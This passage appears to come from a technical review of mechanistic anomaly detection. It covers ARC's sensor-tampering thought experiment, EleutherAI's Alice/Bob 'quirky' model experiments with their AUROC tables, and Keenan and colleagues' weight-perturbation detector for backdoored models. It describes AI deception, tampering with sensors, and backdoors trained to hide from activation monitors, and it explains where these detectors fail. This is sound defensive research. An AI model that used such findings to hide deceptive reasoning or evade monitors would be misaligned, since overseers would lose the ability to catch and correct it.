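The predictions are identical, but only the tampering raises an alarm. The Mahalanobis distance would also detect the tampering here, because t is ten standard deviations from its mean. But that distance would increase just as much for an unusual value of something irrelevant to the prediction, such as the colour of a guard's uniform, which a detector based on the explanation would not flag.

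### Objections to the plan

ARC's essay itself raises several objections. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the reference examples. If the AI system later stops a thief with a new defence, the diamond is safe for a reason absent from the reference set, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

Using two sensors might solve this. A successful defence and a quiet night both affect the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond safe (s in the example), whereas tampering affects them without going through s. The detector could therefore accept any cause that acts through s, even a new one. ARC had not settled the details in 2022. It also suggested that, to catch deception, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise the model more closely there.

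The reference data may also already contain bad reasoning. ARC's plan assumes a limit, ε, on how much of the normal behaviour could have bad causes. The detector raises an alarm if any partial explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour fails to cover the new input.

For example, suppose ε is 1%, so an explanation must cover 99% of the normal behaviour, and mechanisms A, B and C account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of it. A and B together cover 99.5%, so an input that depends on C raises an alarm, whether C is tampering or is harmless but rare. But if C were tampering and accounted for 2%, any explanation that covered 99% would have to include it, and the detector would treat tampering as normal. The plan therefore works only if the operator keeps bad reasoning rare in the reference set and can estimate well how rare it is.

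Finding the explanations is probably the hardest step, and ARC thought there was a good chance that it would be impossible. The vault example assumes that someone has already found s and t inside the model. In a real network, each might be spread over thousands of activations, and researchers might not know to look for them.

ARC recommended practical experiments in the meantime, especially on models with a known second mechanism, such as a backdoor. The experiments below follow that advice, but they fit statistical detectors to a model's internals instead of using heuristic arguments.

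### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, a model with Bob in its prompt answers yes if the city lies east of Greenwich. Its answers for Alice and Bob therefore agree about Berlin but differ about Sydney.

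The trusted reference set contained Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used prompts for both characters from the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but need help with the hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict from the activations whether Alice would call a statement true. For each prompt, they combined the probes' outputs into one short vector and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for the trusted prompts. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer even when the prompt named Bob, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. Such disagreement between layers would be rare in Alice's prompts, which may be why the method worked.

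The two best types of probe had an average AUROC of 0.95 across 11 datasets. Mallen and colleagues left out a twelfth dataset, on city populations, because all its easy questions had the same answer. Detection was nearly perfect on most datasets where the models behaved clearly differently for Alice and Bob, but on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROC was only 0.72 to 0.83.

These figures compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so they don't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. If Alice's hard questions look unusual next to her easy ones, a threshold set on the easy ones could flag many correct answers. Mallen and colleagues mention this problem but don't choose a threshold.

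### More names

All the trusted prompts contained the name Alice, and none of Bob's prompts did, so a detector could have scored perfectly by checking for that name. EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, therefore built a harder version with 16 names used like Alice and 16 used like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts used the twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

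Johnston and colleagues compared detection with and without the added names on Mistral 7B, using the Mahalanobis distance of the activations. Adding names improved detection on only one dataset, modular addition, and made it much worse on many of the others. The early average of 0.95 probably depended partly on recognising names.

The extra names may not have removed this shortcut completely. The model had learned during training which names behave like Bob, and its activations may represent that group directly. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the datasets where Mistral failed to learn different behaviour for the two groups, yet their best detector separated the groups perfectly on it. This suggests that the shortcut remained, because a detector that responded only to the faulty rule should have found little difference between the groups.

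### Results on Mistral and Llama 3.1

Johnston and colleagues tested many combinations of features and scores on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors had access to only the trusted data before scoring each test prompt. Others could also use the whole unlabelled test set, which suits an operator who reviews collected traffic but not one who must catch the first failure as it happens.

The table gives average AUROCs. Quantum entropy is the only method in the table that uses the whole test set. It gives high scores to prompts that stand out in directions where the test set varies more than the trusted data. The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data is around a point with how densely packed it is around that point's neighbours. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features.

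| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Causal effects on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Causal effects on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Causal effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
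| Sparse autoencoder features | Number never active in trusted data | not tested | 0.737 |

Quantum entropy was best on both models. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already found it best among methods that score a whole batch. Access to the test set did not guarantee success, since another method that used it averaged only 0.828 on Mistral. That method fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and one to the test data, then compares the two likelihoods.

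Quantum entropy probably also did better because anomalies were common in the test set. A shift that affects half the inputs adds about 25 times as much variance as the same shift affecting 1% of them, by the formula in the section on batches. The advantage is therefore likely to be smaller for an operator looking for rare failures.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000 for addition, multiplication and modular addition, but only 0.622 for the hemisphere questions and 0.571 for NLI, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Those two scores are low partly because of a flaw in the test, since Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob on either dataset. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their tables for individual datasets include some, so the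 averages may too.

Llama learned different behaviour on the population questions and on judging whether reviews are positive, but the detectors averaged 0.494 and 0.528 on these two tasks across all methods, about the same as chance. A second update from EleutherAI found that Llama's answers were less confident than Mistral's and closer to the truth even for Bob, so there was less unusual behaviour to detect. But Llama still clearly followed Bob's rules on some datasets where detection failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably catching it, and lowered the work's priority.

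Detection was also harder when the balance of correct answers differed between easy and hard questions. In SciQ, more than 99% of the correct answers to the easy questions were "true", while more than 99% of those to the hard questions were "false". A detector trained on the easy questions would therefore flag Alice's hard questions as unusual, as well as Bob's. Johnston and colleagues kept the dataset as a test of such shifts, and the best AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642.

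### Why causal effects did not beat plain activations

An activation can be unusual without influencing the answer, so features that measure influence should be better suited to finding unusual reasons. EleutherAI tried to build such features with *attribution patching*, which estimates how much replacing one attention head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Attention heads are components that move information between tokens.

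To estimate the effect, the researcher multiplies the change in each coordinate of the head's output by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the preference is to that coordinate, and adds the results. If the replacement would change two coordinates by 2 and −1, and their gradients are 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Repeating this for every head gives a list of effects for each prompt, which the detector scores the same way it scores activations. In another version, the researcher measures the effect on a probe instead of on the answer.

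Neither version was consistently better than plain activations. In EleutherAI's first update, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations averaged 0.871 on Mistral, compared with 0.853 for the best method based only on causal effects. Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.816 for the same distance, which puts it behind the causal-effects method. The ranking on Mistral isn't reliable because the gaps are small and the figures changed between publications. On Llama, activations did slightly better.

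The methods often succeeded on different tasks. On Mistral's NLI questions, one detector based on causal effects scored 0.939, while the Mahalanobis distance of the activations scored 0.568. On most other datasets, the distance scored at least 0.988 and causal effects typically scored around 0.9. Simple combinations had lower average scores than the 0.871 for activations alone. Joining the two sets of features gave 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843.

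The results may have been disappointing partly because the features covered only attention heads, though EleutherAI's experiments don't establish this. When EleutherAI compared matched prompts for Alice and Bob, a connection between two MLP blocks near the end of the network seemed to play a large part in switching between the characters on several datasets, and measurements of attention heads would miss that connection.

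The scores may also have been too simple. On the population questions, the effects in one early layer varied much more for Bob than for Alice without forming a separate cluster. EleutherAI thought more sophisticated scores might make use of such patterns.

The test may give detectors that use activations an advantage. If activations encode whether a name belongs to Bob's group, a detector can separate the prompts without finding the faulty rule. Features restricted to causal effects would benefit less from this shortcut, and might compare better with activations on anomalies that the prompt doesn't label this way.

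### Distance between the groups

Very different detection methods tended to do well on the same datasets and layers. Across these, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on activations, and 0.99 with those of the sparse autoencoder's count of new features. The correlation with the AUROCs of causal effects was lower, at 0.60. This suggests that success depended less on the formula than on how far apart the two groups were in the model's internal representations.

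EleutherAI measured this separation as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

This pattern is unsurprising in high dimensions. Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of one within either group. If S is 0.01, the groups' means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, but with so many dimensions the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.62. If S is 0.1, the means are about 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is above 0.99.

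Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and S doesn't account for this. Bob's prompts could be easy to detect despite a small S if they differ from normal prompts in a direction where normal prompts barely vary. That may explain the exceptions EleutherAI found in layers of Mistral on the population, addition and subtraction questions.

An operator can't use S to predict whether a detector will catch an unknown anomaly, because calculating S requires examples of that anomaly. EleutherAI tried the total variance of the model's outputs as a substitute, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in S. The operator can still calculate S for known failures and use it to reject layers where even those are hard to detect.

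### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried its detectors on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. On a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, which is trained to resist such images, the distance did no better than chance, and detection based on causal effects did only slightly better.

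A likely explanation is that robust training stops small changes to an image from moving the activations very far. This protects the classifier but also removes the signal the detector relies on. EleutherAI did not test attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, so even the 0.8 may overstate how well the detector works.

### Testing for shared mechanisms by changing the weights

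Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. They look for signs that a new input depends on the same parts of the model as trusted examples do, by making small random changes to the weights. If two inputs use the same mechanism, a change that damages the model's answer to one should tend to damage its answer to the other. The method has four steps:

1. Sample many slightly altered copies of the model, using a procedure that keeps them close to the original weights and favours copies that still perform well.
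2. Run each trusted example through every copy and record its loss, which measures how far the copy's output is from the right answer.
3. Do the same for the new input, using the original model's own answer in place of the right one, which nobody may know.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results. A low average indicates an anomaly.

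Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four altered copies. A new input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues average the correlations within each class and use the highest average, since a normal picture of a cat only needs to resemble other pictures of cats.

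Their theory is that a hidden mechanism should depend mostly on directions in weight space that barely affect trusted examples, because ordinary testing would expose a mechanism that spoiled the model's normal performance. Changing the weights along those directions alters the loss on the anomaly but barely changes the loss on trusted examples, so the two losses don't move together.

On language models with several types of backdoor, the method consistently had an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when attackers had trained the model to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations. On image models, it averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This score rewards stopping the attack and penalises lost accuracy. Keenan and colleagues also report early evidence that the method detects adversarial and out-of-distribution images.

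These results are much stronger than EleutherAI's, but they come from different tests. A backdoor may also be unusually easy to separate from normal processing because an attacker adds it for a separate purpose. In ARC's paperclip example, honest and deceptive predictions rely on the same model of the world, so most changes to the weights would affect both, and the correlation could stay high. The method also has to run every new input through many altered copies of the model, so an operator would probably use it only on inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less compute.
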